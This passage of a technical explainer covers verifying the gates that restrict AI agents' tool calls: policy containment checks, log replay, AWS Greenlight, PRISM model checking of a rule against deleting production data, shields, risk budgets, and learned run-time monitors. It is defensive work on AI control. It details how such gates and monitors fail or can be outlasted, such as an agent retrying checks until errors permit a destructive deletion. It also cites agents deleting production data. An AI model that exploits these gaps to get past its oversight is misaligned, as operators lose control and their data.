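The prototype, still a draft in June 2026, refused to approve policies with features it didn't model, such as explicit prohibitions. For example, a maximum might allow everything except `POST` requests under `/admin/`. If the prover ignored that exception, it could approve a candidate that allows the forbidden requests. The prototype also couldn't yet compare policies that differ in which MCP tools an agent may use. Its author wrote in the OpenShell pull request that the missing features were engineering work and that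 the approach itself had no major gap.

A candidate can be within the maximum and still give the agent far more access than it needs, so the prototype also scores how much a candidate adds to the current policy. One exact new permission adds 1 point, and a pattern ending in `**` adds another 6. Z3 proves which permissions are new, but the point values are a judgement. Under the cautious limit of 1 point, an agent could gain access to one more issue but not to all of NVIDIA's projects.

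Neither check shows whether the security team chose the right maximum. If that maximum allows `DELETE` requests to the hosting provider, a policy that lets the agent delete production will pass the containment check.

### Replaying recorded calls

The last check before deployment is to run the rules over calls agents have already made. For each call the rules would block, someone decides whether the block is right. This is the best way to find rules that are too strict, because real work includes exceptions that nobody mentioned when writing the rules. Waghmare and Sufi's replay, for instance, showed how often their default gate would interrupt harmless runs.

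The recorded traces have to include everything the rules refer to. In Kekatos and colleagues' test, for example, missing approvals caused false alarms. If operators gave their approvals in a chat channel, the team has to add those approvals to the traces before the replay.

Replay is much weaker at finding rules that are too lenient. Most recorded calls are harmless, and a team can't tell from a log with no wrongful deletions whether the rules would stop one. The team can add traces of known incidents, such as the PocketOS deletion, and check a sample of the calls that the rules allow. Replay also can't reveal what an agent would have tried instead after a block, because the recording continues as if the call had run.

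### AWS Greenlight

AWS Greenlight combines several of these checks in one product. AWS promises that the service keeps agents within set boundaries, so that companies can let them run autonomously (*亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, "AWS launches Amazon Greenlight, letting companies truly trust AI agents").

According to Pogorelec, a team using Greenlight selects materials such as procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls, and a language model drafts policies from them. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. After deployment, Greenlight can propose updates based on recent activity, and the team must approve these too.

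Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, adds that the analysis covers combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted by CBINEWS, says that the solver explores every order in which an agent could call its tools, and that rules can depend on what has already happened in the task. If he is right, Greenlight provides some of the analysis of sequences that Dogwood lacks for its temporal conditions.

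According to Dickson, AWS's documentation openly states the assumptions. The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, which is the same problem as with "prod". The access check applies to the gateway that the customer names and doesn't show that the agent can't reach a different one. Some queries also end without an answer.

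Dickson's main reservation is that mathematics can prove a rulebook consistent but not right. Many companies keep their rules in folders, in long-serving employees' memories, or in unwritten exceptions, and a language model can draft only from what it receives. Drafting from logs can also turn bad practice into rules. If agents have been deleting volumes without a backup for months, the model may write a rule that permits it. Replaying the same logs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the rule came from them. Recordings that the drafting model didn't use are a better test, although even these may contain the same bad practice.

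### Rules that nobody wrote

All of these checks compare a formula with something that already exists, such as a document, an expected verdict, another rule or a log. A danger nobody has thought of may not appear in any of them. A team could translate rule B perfectly and still lose the production data because the agent overwrites the volume instead of deleting it.

The gate's default, meaning what it does when no rule covers an action, matters most here. In Sistla and colleagues' example, the monitor allows any such action. Greenlight instead blocks tools and network destinations until the team approves them. That stops an agent from using an "overwrite" tool that nobody considered. It doesn't help if the team has approved a general storage tool for resizing volumes and the same tool can also overwrite them. Bellamkonda would ask AWS whether the gate allows an action that no rule covers,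 blocks it or asks a person. For actions within an approved tool, each team has to decide this itself.

Requirements on outcomes can expose some missing rules. The requirement "the production data still exists" covers every way of losing the data, so the team doesn't have to foresee each one when writing it. A model checker would find a run that obeys rule B but violates this requirement by overwriting the data, but only if someone had included an "overwrite" action in the model of the staging volume.

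## Running the model checker and deriving the permitted actions

Rule B allows the agent to delete the volume named "staging" only after two "staging" reports and no "production" report. The rule is worth enforcing only if it keeps the probability of destroying production data within the required limit of 0.001 per request. A model checker can determine whether it does, and the example is small enough that readers can follow the calculation by hand.

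### Combining the rule with the model

Whether a deletion violates rule B depends on the earlier reports. To track them, a model checker translates the rule into its five-state automaton and pairs each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton. When the agent acts, the MDP moves randomly to its next state, and the automaton moves according to what just happened. The probability of breaking the rule is the probability of reaching a pair whose automaton state is "rule violated".

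In the staging model, the variables *n* and *r* already record what the automaton would track, so the pairs are the model's ordinary states. Without a gate, the highest probability of breaking rule B is 1, because a strategy can delete the volume immediately. A gate that enforces the rule removes every call that would lead to "rule violated". This leaves a smaller MDP, in which the checker can compute how likely the remaining strategies are to destroy production data.

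In PRISM's language, the smaller MDP looks like this:

```
mdp
const double prior = 0.05;
const double err = 0.1;

module volume
  t : [0..2] init 2;  // 0 staging, 1 production, 2 undecided
  n : [0..2] init 0;  // "staging" reports
  r : [0..1] init 0;  // any "production" report
  d : [0..1] init 0;  // volume deleted

  [start]  t=2 -> prior : (t'=1) + (1-prior) : (t'=0);
  [check]  t=0 & d=0 -> (n'=min(n+1,2));
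  [check]  t=1 & d=0 -> (1-err) : (r'=1) + err : (n'=min(n+1,2));
  [delete] t<2 & d=0 & n=2 & r=0 -> (d'=1);
  [stop]   t<2 -> true;
endmodule

label "prod_deleted" = t=1 & d=1;
label "scratch_deleted" = t=0 & d=1;
```

The gate is the condition `n=2 & r=0` in the "delete" line. Removing `r=0` gives rule A, and removing both conditions leaves no gate. The model has 19 reachable states without a gate, 13 under rule A and 12 under rule B.

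The query for the worst case is:

`Pmax=? [ F "prod_deleted" ]`

According to PRISM's *The P operator*, this query returns the highest probability over all strategies. To get a yes-or-no answer instead, the designer writes `P<=0.001 [ F "prod_deleted" ]`.

### Solving for the worst case

Let *x*(*s*) be the highest probability of reaching a bad state from state *s*. As Baier and colleagues explain, these values satisfy three conditions:

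- *x*(*s*) = 1 if *s* is bad.
- *x*(*s*) = 0 if no bad state is reachable from *s*.
- Otherwise, *x*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ P(*s*, *a*, *t*) × *x*(*t*), summed over all next states *t*.

The third line is a Bellman equation. For each action, it averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, and then it takes the largest average. Value iteration solves the equations by setting *x*(*s*) to 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applying the third line to every state. After *k* rounds, *x*(*s*) is the highest probability of reaching a bad state within *k* steps.

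Under rule B, when the target is production and no check has reported "production", the value depends on the number of "staging" reports. With two, the agent can delete the volume, so the value is 1. With one, the best move is to check again. This gives a "production" report with probability 0.9, which rules out deletion, and a second "staging" report with probability 0.1, so the value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. With none, the same reasoning gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The name refers to production with probability 0.05, so the value of the start state is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

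Under rule A, a "production" report changes nothing, and the agent can try again. The value with one "staging" report then satisfies *x* = 0.9*x* + 0.1, so *x* = 1. The value with no reports is also 1, and the value at the start state is 0.05. The worst case without a gate is also 0.05, reached by a strategy that deletes the volume at once. Rule A only makes the agent wait for two errors, which are certain to occur if it keeps checking.

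| Rounds of value iteration | Checks that fit | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.0041 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 18 | 0.027 | 0.0005 |
| 50 | 48 | 0.048 | 0.0005 |
| Limit | Any number | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

One step fixes the target and another deletes the volume, so *k* rounds allow at most *k* − 2 checks. The table therefore also gives the risk if the gate adds a limit on checks to rule A. The worst case is 0.0041 with at most five checks and 0.0014 with at most three, which still exceeds the bound. A limit of two would meet the bound, but both checks would then have to report "staging", which rule B already requires.

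A real model checker wouldn't need 50 rounds to detect the problem with rule A. Baier and colleagues note that analyzing the model's graph finds all states whose maximum probability is exactly 0 or 1, without numerical iteration.

### The chance of finishing the task

A gate that refuses every deletion has a risk of 0, so the designer should also compute the best chance of a legitimate deletion:

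`Pmax=? [ F "scratch_deleted" ]`

Under rule B the maximum is 0.95, which is the best possible value because the other 5% of requests refer to production and nobody should carry them out. An agent can reach it by checking twice and deleting if both reports are "staging", with a risk of 0.0005. The minimum is 0, since the agent may always stop without doing anything.

The 0.95 holds only if a check never reports a staging volume as production. A single "production" report permanently blocks the deletion, so if checks made this error 2% of the time, two correct reports in a row would have probability 0.98² ≈ 0.96, and the best chance of a legitimate deletion would fall to about 0.91.

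### Changing the assumptions

Under rule B, the worst-case risk is `prior` × `err`². If the name refers to production in 20% of requests instead of 5%, the risk rises to 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, twice the bound. Requiring a third "staging" report would reduce it to 0.0002.

A third report wouldn't help if every check reads the same wrong label. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, however many checks the agent runs. The model checker can't detect this, because the PRISM model draws each check's error independently. To represent a shared error, the designer would have to add a variable that records whether the label is wrong and draw its value once at the start.

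With independent errors and the original prior, rule B tolerates error rates up to about 14%. For models too large to solve by hand, Baier and colleagues describe parameter synthesis, which divides the possible values of unknown probabilities into regions that meet a bound and regions that don't. They report results for models of about 100,000 states with two to four unknowns.

If a probability is known only as a range, PRISM can search the range as well as the strategies. The query then becomes `Pmaxmax=?`, where the first "max" refers to the strategies and the second to the probabilities. With a prior between 0.03 and 0.08 and an error rate between 0.05 and 0.12, the result is 0.08 × 0.12² ≈ 0.0012. Rule B fails to meet the bound over these ranges, even though they contain the original values of 0.05 and 0.1.

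### Computing the permitted actions

So far, a person wrote the rule and the model checker evaluated it. It's also possible to start from the requirement on the outcome and compute which actions to permit. The result is a shield, a gate that lists the permitted actions in each state. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching a bad state if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

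risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*, *a*, *t*) × *m*(*t*)

Here *m*(*t*) is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from *t*. Value iteration computes it by using "min" in place of "max". The shield permits every action whose risk doesn't exceed a threshold.

For the staging volume, the gate can't see the target, so the risk of deletion has to depend on the reports. It equals the probability that the volume is production, given those reports:

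| Reports so far | Risk of "delete" | Permitted at a threshold of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Check, stop |
| One "staging" | 0.0052 | Check, stop |
| Two "staging" | 0.0005 | Check, delete, stop |
| Any "production" | 1 | Check, stop |

Checking has no risk because the agent can always stop afterwards. The table matches rule B, although the calculation used only the model and the threshold. If the prior were 0.2, the risk after two "staging" reports would be 0.0025, and the shield would automatically require a third report.

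In states where no action meets the threshold, Pranger and Könighofer's shield permits the least risky actions, so the threshold no longer holds. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) tests a shield with a similar fallback and a 5% threshold. In a simulation where one aircraft must avoid another, the shield relied mostly on the fallback, and the trained agent failed in 8.3% of episodes with the shield and 7.3% without it. A gate can avoid this problem if stopping is harmless, but stopping halfway through a database migration may be as bad as continuing.

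Pranger and Könighofer point out that PRISM can output one optimal strategy but not the full set of permitted actions. Their own tool, Tempest, outputs the full set. A Python library now lets users supply a PRISM model, a query and a threshold and get back the shield. The shield is computed once, in advance, so at run time the gate only translates the current situation into a state and looks up the permitted actions for that state.

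### Filtering before the choice or correcting after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent the list of permitted actions, while a post-shield replaces the chosen action if the table doesn't permit it. An ordinary tool-call gate resembles a post-shield, except that it usually blocks the call and leaves the agent to propose another.

Filtering a language model's actions beforehand requires intervening while the model writes. MENTOR, the gate by Anand and colleagues that enforces company manuals, has a mode that does this. While the model writes a tool's name, MENTOR sets to zero the probability of any token (a word or piece of a word) that can only lead to forbidden tools. It also raises the probability of tokens that lead towards fulfilling an unfinished duty. In its other mode, MENTOR doesn't change the model's output, but blocks forbidden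 calls and returns a message suggesting a next call.

Anand and colleagues compared the modes on bank tasks from SOPBench (then called AgentOrca). The table gives the estimated share of tasks that succeed in all five runs.

| | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0% | 37% | 82% | 33% |
| Block and advise | 76% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Filter tokens as well | 43% | 63% | 84% | 67% |

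On this benchmark, filtering lowered every score compared with advice alone. On another, it raised the success rate of Llama, which sometimes failed to act on the advice, from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. Filtering requires access to the model's token probabilities, and engineers have to rebuild it for each model's tool-call format. The later check is still needed because filtering treats each argument separately and can let through a forbidden combination.

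MENTOR's shield models the agent and the environment as opponents in a game without probabilities, and forbids any call after which the environment could force a violation. It is therefore stricter than a monitor that checks only the next step. For example, suppose an agent must restart a service after changing its settings. Closing the connection to the server before the restart breaks no rule at that moment, but it makes the restart impossible, so a game-based shield would block it.

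### When small risks add up

Shields come from reinforcement learning, where an agent may otherwise try dangerous actions while it learns. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe how they developed. The classical shield, published by Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018, blocks every action that could lead to a bad state with any positive probability. For a rule about the trace, such as rule B, this works well because the gate can see every violation coming. For the outcome "production data destroyed", it would never permit a deletion. Later shields therefore tolerated some risk at each step. (Cano Córdoba, in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), extended the classical kind in another direction, to agents that receive their observations late.)

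Limiting the risk of each action doesn't keep the risk of the whole run below the same limit. If a shield permits any action with a risk of up to 0.001, an agent that takes 100 actions at that limit has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance that at least one goes wrong. The staging example avoids this problem only because the agent deletes a single volume. An agent that deletes 100 volumes in one session could stay within the threshold at every step and still exceed a session limit of 0.001 by a factor of about 95.

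The shield that Brorholt and colleagues tested has this weakness, as they acknowledge. It looks ahead a fixed number of steps and does not account for the risk the agent has already taken. In one test, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the trained agent took that road and failed in 40.1% of episodes, exactly as often as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, it never failed, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In a second test, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced failures from 47.1% to 1.5% and nearly eliminated the reward. A gate's lookahead therefore has to cover the longest session the agent can have. The queries above do this automatically because they use the operator F without a step limit.

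### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When the limit on total risk is 0, the classical shield keeps every agent within the limit and never interferes with an agent that would have stayed within it anyway. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can do both.

Their proof needs only five states. In a version with volumes, a coin toss assigns the agent either volume 1 or volume 2, both of which hold production data, and the probability of destroying data must not exceed 0.5. An agent that would delete volume 1 but leave volume 2 alone is within the limit, because it destroys data only half the time. So is an agent that would delete only volume 2. A shield that never interferes with acceptable agents must therefore permit both deletions. But it then also permits an agent that deletes whichever volume it gets, which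 destroys data with probability 1. The shield's decision can depend only on how the coin landed, not on what the agent would have done if it had landed the other way.

Heck and colleagues respond with less permissive shields. Their method starts from the classical shield and goes through recorded runs, adding one permitted choice at a time. It keeps each addition only if the worst case over everything the shield now permits remains within the limit. In the example, the shield would permit whichever deletion appears first in the log and block the other. They compared these shields with older ones on several simulated tasks. The table shows two of those tasks, with an agent that ignores safety.

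| Shield | Drone delivery, limit 0.2: risk | Actions allowed | Power management, limit 0.05: risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | All | 0.479 | All |
| Classical | 0 | 21% | 0 | 77% |
| Limit per step | 0.240 | All | 0.479 | All |
| Built from logs | 0.200 | 66% | 0.050 | 85% |
| Built during use | 0.160 | 54% | 0.047 | 84% |
| Built from logs, no memory | 0.054 | 24% | 0.044 | 84% |

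In both tasks, the shield with a per-step limit never intervened, and the risk exceeded the limit. The new shields kept the risk within the limit and allowed more actions than the classical shield. Memory made a large difference for the drone but almost none for power management. The shield built during use was the slowest, but it answered at least 700 queries per second, so it would add little to the seconds a language model takes to produce a call.

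A shield built during use has to block a new choice the first time it comes up and can permit it only from the next run onwards. Heck and colleagues prove that updating the shield in the middle of a run can let unsafe agents through, even if every version of the shield is safe by itself. This is because, as in the coin example, each side could get its own exception. A gate that learns from its own log should therefore keep its permissions fixed until the session ends.

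### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep the total risk within the limit by tracking how much of the limit remains. Their shield starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must also be at least the lowest risk the agent can achieve from that state.

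For the staging volume, the budget starts at 0.001. The first check reports "staging" with probability 0.955 and "production" with probability 0.045. The agent has no reason to delete after a "production" report, so it can assign a budget of 0 to that case and 0.001 / 0.955 ≈ 0.00105 to the other. Deleting after one "staging" report would have a risk of 0.0052, which exceeds the budget. After a second "staging" report, the risk is 0.0005 and the budget is still about 0.00105, so the shield permits the deletion.

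Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, in a finite model, every strategy their shield admits is safe, and that with exact values it admits strategies as good as any safe one. This is consistent with the theorem about the coin because their agent has to declare in advance how it will divide the risk. Before the coin lands, the agent must assign a budget of 1 to volume 1 and 0 to volume 2, or the other way round, and the shield enforces that division. A language model does not declare a division, so a gate would need a separate program to divide the budget, and a poor division would block useful work.

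The proofs also hold for the worst-case probabilities within sets of possible values. In simulations, shields that used these sets met the required safety level, while shields that used a single estimate of each probability often violated it when data was scarce. The evidence that the first kind met the level is modest, because each measurement used 15 episodes and three random seeds. With very little data, the sets were so wide that no shield could satisfy the requirement.

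### State explosion

Adding an automaton multiplies the number of states. Ten rules with five automaton states each could multiply it by 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, although many of the combinations can't occur. Tracking many volumes or exact amounts of money increases the number further.

Pranger and Könighofer recommend building the shield from a model that keeps only what the safety property depends on. For example, a shield against deleting production doesn't need the session's spending total, so its model can omit the 11 values that the earlier model used for money. The spending cap gets a separate, equally small model. This works only if the two requirements don't interact. If checking a volume costs money, an agent could run out of budget for the checks that the other shield requires.

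How the software stores the model also affects how large the model can be. PRISM's *Computation engines* describes an explicit engine, which stores the model as matrices, and a symbolic one, which uses decision diagrams that merge repeated parts. The symbolic engine can handle extremely large models if they have a regular structure, but only the explicit engine supports ranges of probabilities or hidden states, so a designer who needs either has to keep the model smaller.

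In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, the largest model had about 87,000 states, and computing the lowest risk for every state took less than a second. A gate for one volume, or for a short deployment procedure, would usually need a far smaller model.

### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so it needs a stopping rule. PRISM has traditionally stopped when the values change by less than a set amount between rounds (by default, a relative change of 10⁻⁶), but a small change doesn't prove that the values are close to the true probabilities.

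Suppose a gate permits deletion after a single "staging" report. Each check of a production volume wrongly returns "staging" with probability one in ten million, ends the session with the same probability, and otherwise times out. An agent that keeps checking will eventually get one of the first two outcomes, with equal probability, so it destroys production with probability 0.5. The model checker's first update raises its estimate of this probability from 0 to only 0.0000001. A program that stops once the absolute change is below 10⁻⁶ would report this value as the risk. Applying the same threshold to the relative change would stop the program after about 900,000 updates, if the software allowed that many, with an estimate of about 0.08.

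*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that ordinary value iteration reaches the intended accuracy in most published case studies. But agents that can retry an action indefinitely are closer to the cases where it falls short, because a long series of tiny risks can add up to a large one.

Interval iteration solves the problem by computing a second sequence of values from above. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) explains that the true value lies between the lower and upper values for the start state, and that the algorithm stops only when these are close enough. If the required bound also lies between them, the correct answer is "unknown", and a team can rerun the check with higher precision.

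The upper values can get stuck above the correct value, as they do in the staging model. Under rule B, when a production volume has one "staging" report, "stop" leaves the state unchanged and "check" has a value of 0.1. The Bellman equation becomes *x* = max(*x*, 0.1), which every number from 0.1 to 1 satisfies. The lower sequence reaches the correct value of 0.1, but the upper one starts at 1 and stays there. The software must therefore find and remove such loops before it starts iterating.

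Two later methods reduce the computation needed for the upper values. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) computes them during the iteration. *Optimistic Value Iteration* runs the ordinary algorithm first, then picks a candidate upper bound slightly above the result and checks whether it is valid. It may need many attempts on difficult models.

### Verifying the model checker

A model checker is a large program that nobody has proved correct. Schäffeler (2025), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, lists four ways its results can be wrong: programming errors, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in outside libraries. Even methods designed to be sound have had problems. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration contained a mistake that shows up on only one model in a standard benchmark collection.

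Rounding matters because computers usually store probabilities in binary with limited precision, and even 0.1 has no exact binary form. Exact fractions avoid rounding errors but can be much slower. The difference in speed is irrelevant for 12 states, so exact fractions are the better choice for a small model. For larger models, Schäffeler and colleagues wrote a version of interval iteration that always rounds the lower values down and the upper values up. They proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

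Alternatively, a fast, unverified model checker can find the answer and a small verified program can check it. Schäffeler and colleagues built such a program to check Storm's results. This program receives a certificate. For an upper bound on risk, the certificate can be a list with one number per state. Bad states must have the number 1, and for every state and every permitted action, the weighted average of the next states' numbers must not exceed the state's own number. If both conditions hold, no strategy can have a higher risk than the number at the start state.

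For rule B, the certificate assigns 0.0005 to the start state. For a production volume without a "production" report, it assigns 0.01 after no "staging" reports, 0.1 after one and 1 after two. The state in which production is gone also gets 1, and all other states get 0. A single pass over the model can confirm these numbers. If someone later edits the gate to permit deletion after one report, the same pass fails, because that deletion leads from a state with the number 0.1 to a state with the number 1.

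## Estimating the probabilities from recorded runs

The certificate for rule B proves a risk of at most 0.0005, provided that 5% of requests refer to production and a check of a production volume errs 10% of the time. Both percentages are invented. A team with a real agent rarely knows such numbers, but it usually has logs from which it can count how often one situation followed another.

### From logs to a Markov chain

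Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) learn a Markov chain from logs and use it to warn of violations before they happen. One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. They first called the system Pro2Guard, then renamed it *ProbGuard*, and presented the final version at the software engineering conference ASE in October 2026.

An expert first picks the yes-or-no facts that the rule depends on: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether ten minutes have passed. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. Software then translates every log into a sequence of these states and counts the transitions. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases. The estimated probability of that transition is 31/184,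 or about 17%. The result is a Markov chain rather than an MDP because the counts don't separate the agent's choices from their effects.

A transition that never occurs in the logs would get a probability of 0, although it may just be rare. Wang and colleagues therefore smooth the counts by adding 1 to every transition that the expert considers possible:

P(*s*′ | *s*) = (*n*(*s*, *s*′) + 1) / (*n*(*s*) + *k*(*s*))

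Here *n*(*s*, *s*′) is the number of transitions from *s* to *s*′, *n*(*s*) is the total number out of *s*, and *k*(*s*) is the number of possible next states. If the kitchen state has three possible next states, the 17% hardly changes, and a transition with no occurrences gets 1/187, or about 0.5%. That 0.5% comes entirely from the added 1 and is five times the staging volume's limit of 0.001, so we can't tell from a smoothed count this small whether the limit holds.

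While the agent runs, the monitor finds the current state and looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from there on. PRISM computes these probabilities from the chain. If the probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In one example the probability is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the agent receives a warning with the rule, the current state and the risky transition. Computing the probability takes 430 ms on average. With probabilities stored in advance, the delay is 5 to 28 ms for models of up to 16 states.

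### How many runs the statistical bound requires

The method of Wang and colleagues comes with a bound that has two parameters, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. The bound holds once the logs contain enough visits to every state *s*:

*n*(*s*) ≥ (1.1 × *B*)² × (2/ε²) × log(2*m*/δ) × [¼ − (*g*(*s*) − ⅔ε)²]

*m* is the number of states, and *g*(*s*) is the largest distance between ½ and the observed frequency of any next state. *B* measures how much an error in a single transition can grow by the time it reaches the final probability.

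With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks require between 530 and 100,000 runs each. For self-driving cars, *B* is between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same abstract state at more than 99.9% of steps. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped the smoothing for self-driving cars and accepted a weaker guarantee, which requires 185 to 1,016 runs. In both domains, they used 30 runs per task or scenario. They acknowledge that this is too few for the bound, so it doesn't apply to their experimental results.

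An ε of 0.1 is also far too coarse for rare events, because the true risk could be 10% when the computed risk is 0.05%. By the formula, lowering ε to 0.001 multiplies the required visits to a state by about 100 to 10,000, depending on how predictable the next state is.

### The household experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

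| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Dantas and colleagues cite a reduction of 65.37% as evidence for run-time monitoring. This figure compares the last row with the first. They note that it comes from a single study, and they give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty.

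The two figures for runs without a monitor add up to 100%, which suggests that a task counts as completed only if the run was safe. If so, the safe success rate fell from 59% to 48% with the monitor. With warnings, at least 38% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a completed task, and some of these would have succeeded without the monitor. The comparison also doesn't include an agent that gets a general safety reminder at every step, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the learned probabilities.

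### The driving experiment

The driving tests used Apollo, a system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and has no language model. They show that the method works with other kinds of agent but are weak evidence about agents that call tools. The table gives the average warning time before a violation, in seconds.

| Requirement | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
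| Stop for a red light (1) | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop for a red light (2) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop for a red light (3) | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| No collision (1) | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| No collision (2) | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarms on safe runs* | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor gave its longest warning, 38.66 seconds, only at a threshold where it also raised an alarm on every safe run. Only θ = 0.3 produced no false alarms, and warnings at that threshold ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless because one check takes about 0.1 seconds.

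### Learning while the agent runs

AgentGuard, by Koohestani, updates its model while the agent runs. The developer defines the states in a configuration file and adds a logging call to the agent's code. Each time the agent uses a tool, this call sends the transition to a background thread, which updates an MDP and periodically runs the model checker Storm on it. A transition is complete only after the tool has run, so AgentGuard can warn about later steps but can't block the current one.

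Koohestani built a working prototype and connected it to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes software bugs. The prototype prints probabilities to the console and can run a function the developer chooses when a value crosses a threshold. The paper describes possible uses, such as ending a repair when the expected number of remaining steps suggests a loop. It doesn't measure whether the warnings were correct or improved any repairs. Koohestani left two tasks for future work: building the states automatically and rechecking only the changed parts of the model.

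*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first of these. The researchers train a decision tree to predict the agent's next tool and use its branches as states. In a test on 2,000 randomly generated runs of file operations, the software detected unusually long runs and unusual ratios of reads to writes, but it raised many false alarms about the ratios. They have not yet built the step that should reduce such alarms by splitting states further.

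One proposed rule issues a warning when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold. This minimum assumes that the agent follows the safest strategy, so the warning comes only when even that strategy is likely to fail. A gate should instead use the maximum probability of failure over the agent's possible strategies.

### What a learned chain forgets

A Markov chain treats all visits to a state alike, however the agent got there. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested this assumption on 357 runs of Claude Sonnet in 40 simulated office tasks. The state combines the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn this into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". A statistical test rejected the Markov assumption. The current level alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time.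 Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6% but didn't improve the warnings.

Mixing different kinds of task distorted the estimates more. In the chain built from all tasks, an agent at "mild" risk had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5% at "critical" risk. The order is reversed because mild states came disproportionately from communication tasks, every one of which ended in a violation.

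Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain for each type of task. On 72 test runs, their monitor caught 94.7% of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. But the type of task alone predicts violations about as well. By their counts for all 357 runs, a monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task at the start would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%), with false alarms on 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). Their labels are also crude, since an email sent after reading sensitive data can count as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive parts first.

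*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two tests to run before relying on a learned chain. One compares it with a chain in which the next state depends on the last two, and the other compares the predicted and actual number of steps to success. On synthetic logs from a process with a longer memory, the first test rejected the learned chain every time and the second never did. If the chain fails either test, the team should split the logs or redefine the states. The paper applies this method only to synthetic logs.

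Other methods use more of the run. *PrefixGuard* (2026) estimates the risk from everything the agent has done so far, and *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns finite-state machines from twelve public datasets. Both predict whether the agent will fail its task, not whether it will break a safety rule.

### Counting runs for a rare event

A team can also skip the model and count violations directly. If the true violation rate is *p*, then *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001, this drops below 5% at *n* = 2,995, so after about 3,000 runs without a violation, the team can claim a rate below 0.001 with 95% confidence. If one run has a violation, the team needs about 4,740 runs in total to make the same claim. At the same confidence level, thirty runs without a violation only support the claim that the rate is below 9.5%.

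The runs must be independent, and repeating the same tasks doesn't achieve that. Suppose an agent always breaks the rule on 1% of tasks and never on the others, so its violation rate is ten times the limit. If the team runs 30 randomly chosen tasks 100 times each, it has 3,000 runs, but there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that none of them contains a violation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* warns that a shared prompt or a temperature of 0 can also make runs dependent. The household agent in the ProbGuard tests ran at temperature 0, so its 30 runs per task may have been less varied than 30 independent runs would be.

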